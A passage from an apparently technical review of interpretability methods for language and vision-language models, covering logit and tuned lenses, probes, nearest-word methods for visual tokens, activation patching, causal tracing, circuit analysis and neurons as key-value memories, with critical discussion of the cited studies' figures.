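| boat | (0, 1) | logit 0, probability 9% | logit 1.5, probability 7% |

The logit lens gives "hill" at layer 10 and "lake" at the final layer. The layers after layer 10 added (0, 1.5) to the hidden state, which raised the score for "lake" more than the scores for the other words.

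On GPT-2, the intermediate distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the method fails on several other models. On one example text, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top word in more than half the layers was often the input token itself.

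The logit lens systematically favours some words over others, even where the words it produces look plausible. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions and compared them with the average of the model's real outputs. The two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion differ by only 0.0068 bits.

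### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. The later layers may add something other than zero on average, and different layers may represent the same information along different directions. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and a learned vector for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average. If they add (0, 1) on average in the invented model, then b_ℓ = (0, 1) turns the hidden state at layer 10 into (1, 1). The logits become 3, 2 and 1, and "lake" becomes the most likely word, with a probability of 67%. The matrix A_ℓ corrects for differences in the directions that layers use to represent the same information. If layer 10 stored its two numbers in the opposite order from the last layer, A_ℓ would swap them back.

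To train the lens, Belrose and colleagues froze the model, ran it on ordinary text and adjusted A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the lens's distribution was as close as possible to the model's final distribution. For GPT-J, A_ℓ and b_ℓ would contain about 16.8 million numbers per layer, compared with 206 million for a new unembedding matrix. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens on every model family they tried, and its bias was much smaller.

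A lens trained to predict the final output can succeed by using early clues to the answer, before the model has computed it. The worked example shows this weakness, since the tuned lens gives "lake" at layer 10 only because of b, which describes what the later layers tend to do.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model's later layers. They searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, erased each from the model's hidden states, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. So the lens relies on much the same information as the later layers, although this doesn't establish that the model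 had settled on a word by layer 18.

Lenses can also show answers that the model later discards. Belrose and colleagues gave three small models prompts with incorrectly answered examples, repeating an experiment by Halawi and colleagues. The accuracy of the tuned lens's predictions peaked at around 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The models had apparently computed something closer to the right answer before copying the errors in the prompt.

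### Linear probes

Both lenses can only express a hidden state as a prediction of the next token. A linear probe can look for any property that a researcher has labels for. For the presence of water, one would collect hidden states from pictures with and without water and fit a vector w and a number b so that

p(water) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for the first group and low for the second. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then measures accuracy on pictures held back from the fitting. Because w is fitted to one particular layer, the probe works even if that layer's directions have nothing in common with those of W_U.

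Someone has to choose a probe's labels in advance, a limitation that the Bau Lab, a research group, points out in a chapter on lenses. A probe for water can't reveal that the hidden state also represents a cabin. If most of the water pictures are blue, the probe may also learn to detect blue instead of water and still score well. The tuned lens is less prone to this problem because it learns to match the model's own output instead of human labels.

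### Are projected images already words?

Lenses are harder to apply to images. At text positions, training teaches the model to predict the next word. MAGMA's training objective, however, covers only the caption tokens, so it does not train the model's predictions at the 144 visual positions. Applying W_U there may produce words, but there is no reason to expect them to describe the patch.

An alternative method compares a visual token with the model's input embeddings, the vectors that words have when they enter the model. The nearest few words, usually by cosine similarity, serve as a description of the token. If the projection from the vision encoder maps image features to the embeddings of matching words, the token for a patch of lake should be near "lake" or "water".

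In 2023, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, using the version of LiMBeR that joins BEIT, an image network trained without text, to GPT-J, a language model trained without images. They took the projected image vectors for 1,000 COCO photographs and looked up the five tokens nearest to each vector, then did the same for 1,000 random vectors. They scored how well the words matched the photographs using CLIPScore, which is based on the similarity CLIP assigns to a text and an image.

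The words from the random vectors scored 19.22 and the words from the image vectors 19.17, while the model's own captions scored 23.62 and nouns that people had used for the photographs scored 27.89. There was also practically no difference between real and random vectors when their words were compared with written human descriptions. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the projected vectors don't encode interpretable meaning and that the translation into language happens inside the transformer. There they identified MLP neurons that respond to image content and promote related words.

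The null result is clear, but the conclusion goes further than the test supports. The experiment shows only that the vectors weren't close to the embeddings of matching words. The vectors must still have contained information about the photographs, because GPT-J wrote reasonable captions from them and had no other access to the images. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and that the structure of these vector spaces is poorly understood.

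### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

An input embedding is an odd thing to compare an image patch with, because it's the same in every sentence. The embedding of "bank" can't distinguish a river from a building. A few layers later, the hidden state at that position has taken in the surrounding words and represents something more specific. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, therefore compare visual tokens with hidden states of words in context. Their method, LatentLens, works as follows:

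1. Run about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through the language model, such as "stone tower with gold clocks".
2. Store the hidden states of the words at eight different layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token and layer.
3. Take the hidden state of a visual token at any layer and find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity, whichever layer they come from.
4. Return the matching words together with their sentences.

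Other researchers train a separate model to describe hidden states in text, but LatentLens needs no training. For a model like MAGMA, one would presumably build the store with the adapters in place. Krojer and colleagues took a similar precaution with Qwen2-VL, whose training on images had changed the language model's weights.

The LatentLens evaluation covered 15 VLMs. Six were published models, and nine were built for the study by combining three language models with three vision encoders and training only the connecting network. For each model and layer, GPT-5 was shown 100 sampled image patches, each marked in its picture and listed with its five nearest words. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one word named something in the patch, described a related idea or named something elsewhere in the picture. On average over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable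 with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the nearest input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.

Krojer and colleagues trained a tuned lens on visual tokens for four of their models, and it did worse than the logit lens on three of them.

| Vision encoder and language model | LatentLens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with OLMo-7B | 72.3% | 25.2% | 34.3% |
| SigLIP with Qwen2-7B | 74.3% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
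| DINOv2 with LLaMA3-8B | 77.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| SigLIP with LLaMA3-8B | 62.3% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

This makes sense because the tuned lens learns to imitate the model's final prediction at each position, and at visual positions that prediction may be meaningless. In an image containing written words, LatentLens returned "couch" at a patch where the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word after "couch" but not what the patch contained.

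Krojer and colleagues also recorded which layer the nearest stored states came from. Visual tokens that had just entered the language model were usually closest to word states from its middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap. In their models with a frozen language model, visual tokens also change little as they pass through the layers. Their similarity to their starting vectors often stays above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while for text tokens it often drops below 0.4 by layer 4. An image patch seems to enter the language model in roughly the state that a word reaches only after several layers.

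The 68% figure calls for some caution. GPT-5 agreed with human judgements in 84% of 1,020 cases, but the human judges were the researchers themselves. The criterion is also generous, since a word can count if it fits anything in the picture. When the researchers trained a model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, GPT-5 still judged about 38% of that model's visual tokens interpretable, although it accepted only a few generic words, such as "background" and "upper". But a connecting network that had barely begun training scored only 12%, so chance matches can't explain most of the result.

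The average also hides large differences between models. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B but only 33 to 35% on two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. These low scores are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that most visual tokens are interpretable in all the models studied.

### Tokens that carry no information

Some visual tokens may be uninterpretable because there is nothing in them to interpret. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, examined the projected vectors of 10,000 COCO images and sorted them into three groups:

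- Sink tokens are almost the same for every image. Some have unusually large values in the vision encoder, and others attract a lot of attention in the language model.
- Dead tokens also vary little between images, but attract hardly any attention. Their nearest words are punctuation marks and fragments of words.
- Alive tokens lie closer to the word embeddings and differ with the content of the image.

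Only the alive tokens, about 60% of the total, carry information about the particular image. Fan and colleagues report that removing the other 40% doesn't hurt performance. When they deleted the sink tokens from the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B, its average score over four groups of benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8. This is stronger evidence than a list of nearest words because it tests whether the model needs the tokens. The exact shares are less certain, because the paper describes the dead cluster as larger than all the other clusters combined. That doesn't fit with 60% of tokens being alive unless many alive tokens belong to no cluster.

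Fan and colleagues read each token by finding the nearest input embeddings, the same comparison that failed on LiMBeR in 2023. They call their version EmbedLens. The correct label for an object in the image was often among the five words nearest to at least one visual token, even before the first layer of the language model. On models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families, EmbedLens found more correct labels than the logit lens in the early and middle layers.

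They also report that a single alive token can hold an object's identity, its colour and written characters. On most standard tasks, the models did about as well when Fan and colleagues skipped the attention and MLP computations that update the visual tokens. Where this processing did help, the early layers contributed little, and the lengths of the alive tokens' vectors matched those of hidden states in the middle layers. Krojer and colleagues also found a link to the middle layers, using the vectors' directions, and this agreement between different measurements makes the result more convincing.

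### Why the studies disagree

The choice of lens accounts for a large part of the disagreement. With OLMo and CLIP, 34% of visual tokens are interpretable through the logit lens, compared with 72% of the same tokens through LatentLens. If projected images resemble words in the middle layers, comparing them with input embeddings will miss much of their content, and comparing them with the output vocabulary will work mainly near the final layer. Krojer and colleagues found this pattern with the logit lens, which made fewer than 25% of tokens interpretable in the early layers of all nine models they trained, but 60 to 80% at layers 24 and 30 of the three built on OLMo.

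The results also depend on the language model. Using nearest input embeddings, Krojer and colleagues could interpret 34 to 62% of visual tokens in the models built on OLMo, but fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The 2023 conclusion might therefore have seemed right to a researcher who tested only Qwen2, but probably not to one who tested only OLMo.

The studies also counted success differently. Schwettmann and colleagues averaged over all patches, including empty sky and blank walls. Fan and colleagues counted a label as found if any visual token matched it. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens per image, so five words per token give up to 2,880 chances for a match. Both results can be true of the same model if a few patches have a good nearest word and most don't.

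It's less clear why the 2023 test found nothing. LiMBeR had two unusual properties: a purely linear projection and a vision encoder trained without language. Krojer and colleagues tested each separately. Replacing their three-layer connecting network with a single matrix changed the LatentLens result by only 0.2 percentage points. Visual tokens from DINOv2, another encoder trained without text, were about as interpretable as those from CLIP. Neither property seems to prevent interpretable tokens, at least with their language models. That leaves BEIT itself, GPT-J, the less suitable lens and the averaging over patches as possible reasons. Running LatentLens on the original LiMBeR model would help to separate them.

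Present evidence suggests that projected images have interpretable meaning in at least some VLMs. It is still plausible that the transformer, rather than the projection, turns this meaning into specific output words. A visual token can resemble the hidden state for "clocks" in a sentence about a tower long before any layer raises the logit of "clocks". Whether the image "became language" at the projection or later depends on which of these two events the phrase refers to.

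### Readable information may go unused

None of the nearest-word results show that the model uses the information a researcher can read from its hidden states. Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied how their interpretations relate to the model's behaviour. If a VLM calls a red traffic light green, its hidden states may not have contained the right colour, or the model may have failed to use it.

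Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *ENCODED BUT UNUSED*, estimated how often each of these happens. They used 6,074 images in which people had marked objects and labelled their properties. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of an object, and the models chose from a list of answers, with 11 options for colour. LLaVA got 39% of the questions wrong.

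To check whether the right answer was present in the hidden states, they combined the logit lens with a linear probe:

1. Apply the logit lens to every visual token inside the marked object, at every layer.
2. Calculate the share of wrong options that rank below the right one. If "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours, the score is 0.8.
3. Average over the object's visual tokens to get one score per layer.
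4. Pass these scores to a small classifier, trained on examples where the property is present or absent.

The logit lens may work here, despite its poor results elsewhere, because ranking "red" above ten other colours is much easier than ranking it in the top five of tens of thousands of tokens. A second probe used attention weights to check whether the model had located the object. Veikherman and colleagues counted the evidence as encoded only if both probes were positive. On held-out data, the combined probe scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

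By this measure, the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe can be mistaken, they also calculated lower bounds by adding noise to the object and running the probe again:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with nothing detected) / (same share after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probe detected nothing in 15.6% of errors. The published lower bound of 77.5% would follow if the probe detected nothing in about 69% of the noisy versions, since 1 − 15.6/69.3 = 0.775. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

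These bounds assume that when the evidence is missing, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy images. This could fail if the probe picks up associations between words. For example, it might rank "red" highly for a hidden state that encodes only "fire engine", because the two often occur together in text. The noisy images wouldn't reveal this mistake, since noise obscures the fire engine along with its colour. The probe may also be less accurate on the questions a model gets wrong, which are likely to be harder than average.

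Veikherman and colleagues then intervened by adding 2 to the attention scores between the words of the question and the visual tokens of the object, at every layer and in every head. This multiplies the weight on those tokens by about 7.4 relative to other tokens. The method resembles the additive version of AtMan, used to amplify instead of suppress. The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those in which it hadn't, but it also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

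The twofold difference supports the idea that some errors come from unused information, and it is stronger evidence than the probe's results alone because it is causal. But three quarters of the errors with detected evidence stayed wrong, so either more attention isn't enough to make the model use the information, or some of the detections were false. The method also requires the object's location, and the results cover only three simple properties in two models with about 7 billion parameters each. Questions about counting or relations between objects would need a different probe, because finding a cat and a dog in the hidden states doesn't establish which one is on the left.

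## Changing internal states to find which parts cause an output

Strengthening attention to an object corrected some of LLaVA's errors, but it changed every head in every layer at once, so it didn't show which parts mattered. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers copy one internal state from one run of a model into another and measure how much the output changes.

### Activation patching step by step

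Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal states. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state, such as the hidden state at the landmark's last token after layer 10, with the saved state from the clean run.
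4. Let the later layers run as usual and measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

A common measure of the output is the logit difference, m = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). The effect of a patch is then

share restored = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose m is 4 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, a gap of 9. If patching the landmark's last token at layer 10 raises m to 2.2, it restores 7.2 / 9, or 80%, of the gap. If patching the word "in" at the same layer raises m only to −4.1, it restores 10%. So at layer 10, most of the information that separates the two prompts is still at the landmark.

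*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with the probability of the answer in place of the logit difference, which can change the result a lot. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, the two patches in the example would restore 92% and 1% of the probability, so the smaller effect would almost vanish. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this reason.

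The steps above restore part of a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. In noising, they copy a state from the corrupted run into the clean run and check whether the model still gives its original answer. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show that noising and denoising can find different parts. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Noising the head prevents the correct answer, but denoising the head alone doesn't restore it, because the neuron also depends on the word "Peace", which is still corrupted. If instead either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising one restores the answer.

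Patching is also limited to finding parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds parts that handle the person but misses any part that makes the model answer with a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs.

### Ablation, path patching and blocked attention

Zero ablation needs no second prompt, but it sets a component's output to a value the component may never produce. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a component's average output. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces an output with its average over a set of reference prompts. If one entry of a head's output varies between 4 and 6 depending on the name in the prompt, mean ablation sets it to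 5. This removes the information about the name but keeps the constant part that later layers may need.

Path patching isolates a head's direct effect on one chosen target, such as a later head or the logits. Only that target receives the head's changed output, and everything else receives the original.

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The blocked weights become zero, and the remaining weights increase proportionally so that they still sum to 100%. For example, if a position's attention weights on three tokens are 50%, 30% and 20%, blocking the first raises the other two to 60% and 40%. A knockout can block attention to a token from just one position, whereas AtMan weakens the token for every position that attends to it.

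Information can still pass between two positions when attention between them is blocked. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a knockout that stopped a VLM's answer position from attending to the question. Tokens in between could still attend to the question and pass on its content. Accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%, and this drop measures the contribution of the direct link, not of the question itself.

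### Induction heads and a circuit in GPT-2 small

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their small attention-only models in 2021. These heads continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text mentions "Thomas Cole" and later repeats "Thomas", an induction head raises the logit of "Cole". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Cole" also contains the information that "Thomas" came before it. At the second "Thomas", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Cole" and copies it to the output.

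In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that removing induction heads from small attention-only models made the models much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models with MLP blocks was mostly correlational.

Wang and colleagues studied a more specific task, indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model outputs the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it assigned a higher logit to the correct name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

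Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a version of each sentence with three unrelated names, then used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits at the last position with its value from that run. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these, the name movers, attend to a name and copy it to the output. When the researchers passed a name through one of these heads, the name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

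They then patched paths into the name movers to find out why these heads attend to Mary instead of John. The complete circuit has 26 heads and roughly follows these steps:

1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect at the second "John" that this name has already appeared.
2. Another group, the S-inhibition heads, carries this information to the last position and steers the name movers away from "John".
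3. The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

This explanation is much more detailed than a heat map over the input, but it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of their analysis, although the model can't do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are turned off. The circuit also failed the hardest test they designed for it. Two of the heads they found lower the score of the correct name, and the researchers could only guess why.

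### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which uses patching to look for where a model recalls a fact, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored one clean hidden state at a time.

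Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring the outputs of several neighbouring MLP blocks at that token instead recovered up to 6.6 points, while doing the same with attention blocks recovered up to only 1.6. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts as they process the end of the subject's name. They used this idea to build ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such block so that the model gives a new answer.

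In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J at different layers and found that the edits did not work best where tracing had the strongest effect for that fact. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to predictions of where to edit it. ROME's success in changing facts is therefore weaker evidence for the tracing results than it first appeared.

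Causal tracing restores a hidden state, which is a running sum of what the layers so far have added. Restoring it therefore shows that the information has arrived by that layer, but not which layer's weights supplied it. An edit can also work in a place the model doesn't normally use for the fact, as long as later layers pick up the new information. So a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored, and causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit it.

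The noise is also a problem. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this finding and recommend using a second, real prompt instead. Researchers still use noise for VLMs, though. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time.

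### Do images and text use the same circuits?

VLMs often answer a question better when they get the relevant facts as text instead of as an image. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is because the model uses different parts for text and images. They wrote matched text and image versions of five tasks: counting, arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, factual recall and sentiment. In the counting task, the model saw either a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a picture of objects, and had to say how many were of one kind.

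The study covered Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Patching every head and MLP neuron at every position would have taken too many runs, so the researchers estimated each component's effect from gradients:

estimated effect ≈ |(activation in second run − activation in first run) × average gradient|

They averaged the gradient over five points between the two inputs, much as integrated gradients does. For each task and input type, they then selected the smallest set of top-scoring components that kept over 80% of the full model's performance when all other components received activations from a prompt with a different answer. These circuits contained on average 7% of components for text and 15% for images.

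To compare two circuits, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 components with 20 in common would score 20 / 180, or 11%. They also corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes. After this correction, the average overlap was only 18%:

| Part of the prompt | Overlap of text and image circuits | Result of swapping the components |
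|---|---|---|
| Data (the image or the text that replaces it) | near 0% | Performance falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | Little effect |
| Last position, where the answer appears | 38% | Little effect |

At the question, the model mostly uses different components for images and text, but in the swaps one set could replace the other, so the two sets seem to do much the same work despite their low overlap. Only the components that process the image or its textual counterpart have clearly different functions. The exact percentages depend on the 80% cut-off and on circuit size. If a text circuit with 7% of the components lay entirely inside an image circuit with 15%, the uncorrected score would still be only 47%. Much of that size difference probably comes from the large number of image positions, so it should have less effect on the figures for the question and the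 last position.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual states become more similar to the matching text states in later layers, but by then the model has moved much of the image information to other positions. They therefore tried back-patching, which saves the visual states from a later layer and inserts them at an earlier layer in a second run. Accuracy on the visual tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. On 3,000 questions from the standard VQAv2 benchmark, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

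These gains may be somewhat too high. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task, but they don't describe checking those choices on separate questions. For a model with 28 layers, their search covers up to 585 settings, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck. The gains could also come from the extra computation rather than from more text-like states. As a control, the researchers also back-patched the text prompts, which helped less than back-patching the images in about 79% of cases.

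Nikankin and colleagues' explanation is also hard to reconcile with the Mid-Layer Leap that Krojer and colleagues found, where visual tokens entering the model already resemble the middle-layer states of words. But the two studies measured different things. Nikankin and colleagues compared images and text at the same layer, so the similarity could rise because the text states become more like the visual states, even if the visual states barely change.

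### Removing objects from LLaVA's visual tokens

Researchers can also ablate visual tokens to find out where a VLM stores information about an object, much as Schwettmann and colleagues ablated single neurons in LiMBeR. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced selected visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with a visual token averaged over 50,000 images. They used only images with a small target object that the model recognised, but no longer recognised once noise covered it. The table gives the share of correct identifications that became wrong after ablation.

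| Tokens replaced | Average number | Free description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Information about the object is mostly in the tokens for its location in the image and the tokens around them. Choosing tokens by location worked better than choosing them by integrated gradients, a poor result for an attribution method. The images were selected because the model had already failed on them without the object in view, which makes a large drop more likely but doesn't explain the difference between nearby and random tokens.

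Neo and colleagues describe a dataset of 4,318 images, but all their LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests that these results come from only about 40 images. Their results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, show effects in the same direction and appear to be based on several hundred images.

They then blocked attention from the object and its adjacent tokens to the last position on 100 questions. Performance fell to 82% of its normal level when they blocked it in the middle-to-late layers, and to 67% when they blocked it in all layers. They concluded that the model reads the object's identity directly from the visual tokens. Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention, but concluded instead that image information always passes through the words of the question first.

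### When a backup takes over

Salazar and colleagues tried to resolve this disagreement with patching, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. They gave the model pairs of images with the same question but different answers. While the model processed one image, they replaced the hidden states of the question's words with those from the other. If the answer changed to match the other image, the model was using image information stored at the question's words. They also blocked attention along each route and measured the change in accuracy. These are the results for natural images:

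| Task | Answers that followed the patched words | Image to last position blocked | Image to question blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relate two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Locate an object | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

For recognition, the model normally takes information directly from the visual tokens, as Neo and colleagues thought. For questions about how two objects are placed, the visual information first passes through the question's words. The route can also depend on the prompt. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, the information used for recognition partly shifted to the route through the words.

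Attention blocking alone would have missed that the model uses the direct route for recognition. Blocking that route doesn't hurt recognition, because the states of the question's words also contain the object's identity and the model can fall back on them. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the picture with noise and inserting word states from a run with the real picture. The model still named the object correctly 81.9% of the time.

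Neo and colleagues' results imply a less complete fallback than this one, since blocking only the object's tokens reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance by a third. The reason for the difference is unclear, especially as Salazar and colleagues report that their main findings also hold for LLaVA-1.5. In *The Narrow Gate* (2024), cutting off every text position at once left LLaVA without a backup, and its scores on four image tasks fell from between 0.50 and 0.98 to 0.05 or less.

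Text-only models have backups too. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" would lower the logit by only 0.9, and the head would seem much less important than it is.

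### When the patched state is unnatural

An intervention can also exaggerate a part's importance by giving the model a state it would never produce. In the landmark example, m was −5 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run. If a patch damaged the model so badly that it had no preference between Paris and Rome, m would be 0 and the formula would give a share restored of 5 / 9, or 56%, even though the patch contained no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately, which would show that the logit for "Rome" had fallen and the logit for "Paris" hadn't risen.

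Mean ablation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Neo and colleagues used an average visual token partly to keep the vector's length normal, but averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a vector shorter than the typical one. Their control is reassuring, because replacing 40 random tokens elsewhere in the image did almost no harm. Back-patching has a similar limit. When Nikankin and colleagues repeated it several times within a run, accuracy fell in nearly every case, and they suspect the states had become too different from those produced during training.

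A patch with no effect can be just as misleading. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied visual states from layers 2 to 4 of PaliGemma-3B into layers 15 to 17, near the end of the model. The output distribution barely changed, with an average KL divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text states. They took this as proof that visual states change little between those layers. But the output would also stay the same if the model had already extracted the information it needed from the visual tokens and stopped using them by layer 15. The large effect for text is unsurprising because those states include the last position, from which the model predicts the next word. Inserting late visual states from a different image would distinguish the two explanations. If the answer still didn't change, the model was no longer using those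 states, and the original patch couldn't show whether they had changed.

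## What single neurons do

In patching experiments, researchers usually replace a whole hidden state or the full output of a head or MLP block. Some also study single neurons, hoping that each has a function a person can name.

### One concept in photographs, drawings and writing

The best-known examples come from CLIP, the family of networks that includes MAGMA's vision encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described a CLIP neuron that fires for photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and images of the written word "spider". They compared it with a neuron in a human brain that, according to a 2005 study, fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. By contrast, they showed a face neuron from an older image classifier that barely responds to drawings of faces.

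Fortune (2021) reported that another CLIP neuron, for the colour yellow, also fired for the words "banana" and "lemon". Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) cites Goh's view that most of CLIP's neurons show some sign of responding across photographs, sketches and text. Because CLIP uses written words to classify images, a misleading word in a picture can make it name the wrong object. Goh and colleagues confirmed in tests that such attacks work.

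MAGMA's encoder is a larger network of the same type, so some of the numbers in its grid vectors probably behave like the Spider-Man neuron. CLIP learned from images and captions together, so it is unsurprising that some of its neurons link the two. It is less obvious that GPT-J, which learned only from text, would have such neurons.

### MLP neurons as keys and values

For a neuron in a language model, one can ask both what activates it and what it then adds to the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put both into one formula. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP block computes

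MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i

The vector k_i is the neuron's key, a row of the block's first matrix. Its dot product with the incoming vector x measures how well x matches the neuron's pattern, and the function f turns the result into the neuron's activation. The vector v_i, from the second matrix, is the neuron's value or output vector. The block multiplies every output vector by its neuron's activation and adds the total to the residual stream. (These keys and values are separate from those in attention heads.)

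The invented model from the logit lens example had the hidden state (1, 0) after layer 10, with logits of 1 for "lake", 2 for "hill" and 0 for "boat". Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the key (1.5, 0) and the output vector (0, 1). Its activation is 1.5, so it adds (0, 1.5) to the residual stream. This raises the logit of "lake" to 4 and that of "boat" to 1.5 but leaves "hill" at 2, so the model's prediction changes from "hill" to "lake".

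In newer models such as Gemma 2, the activation is a product of two functions of x. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes these models the same way, because the block still adds up output vectors weighted by activations.

Geva and colleagues tested what 160 random neurons respond to in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They found the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a neuron's passages, and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in layer 1 fired for text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 for text that broke off in the middle of a time range, and one in layer 16 for text about TV shows. Patterns of wording were more common in the lower layers and patterns of meaning in the upper ones.

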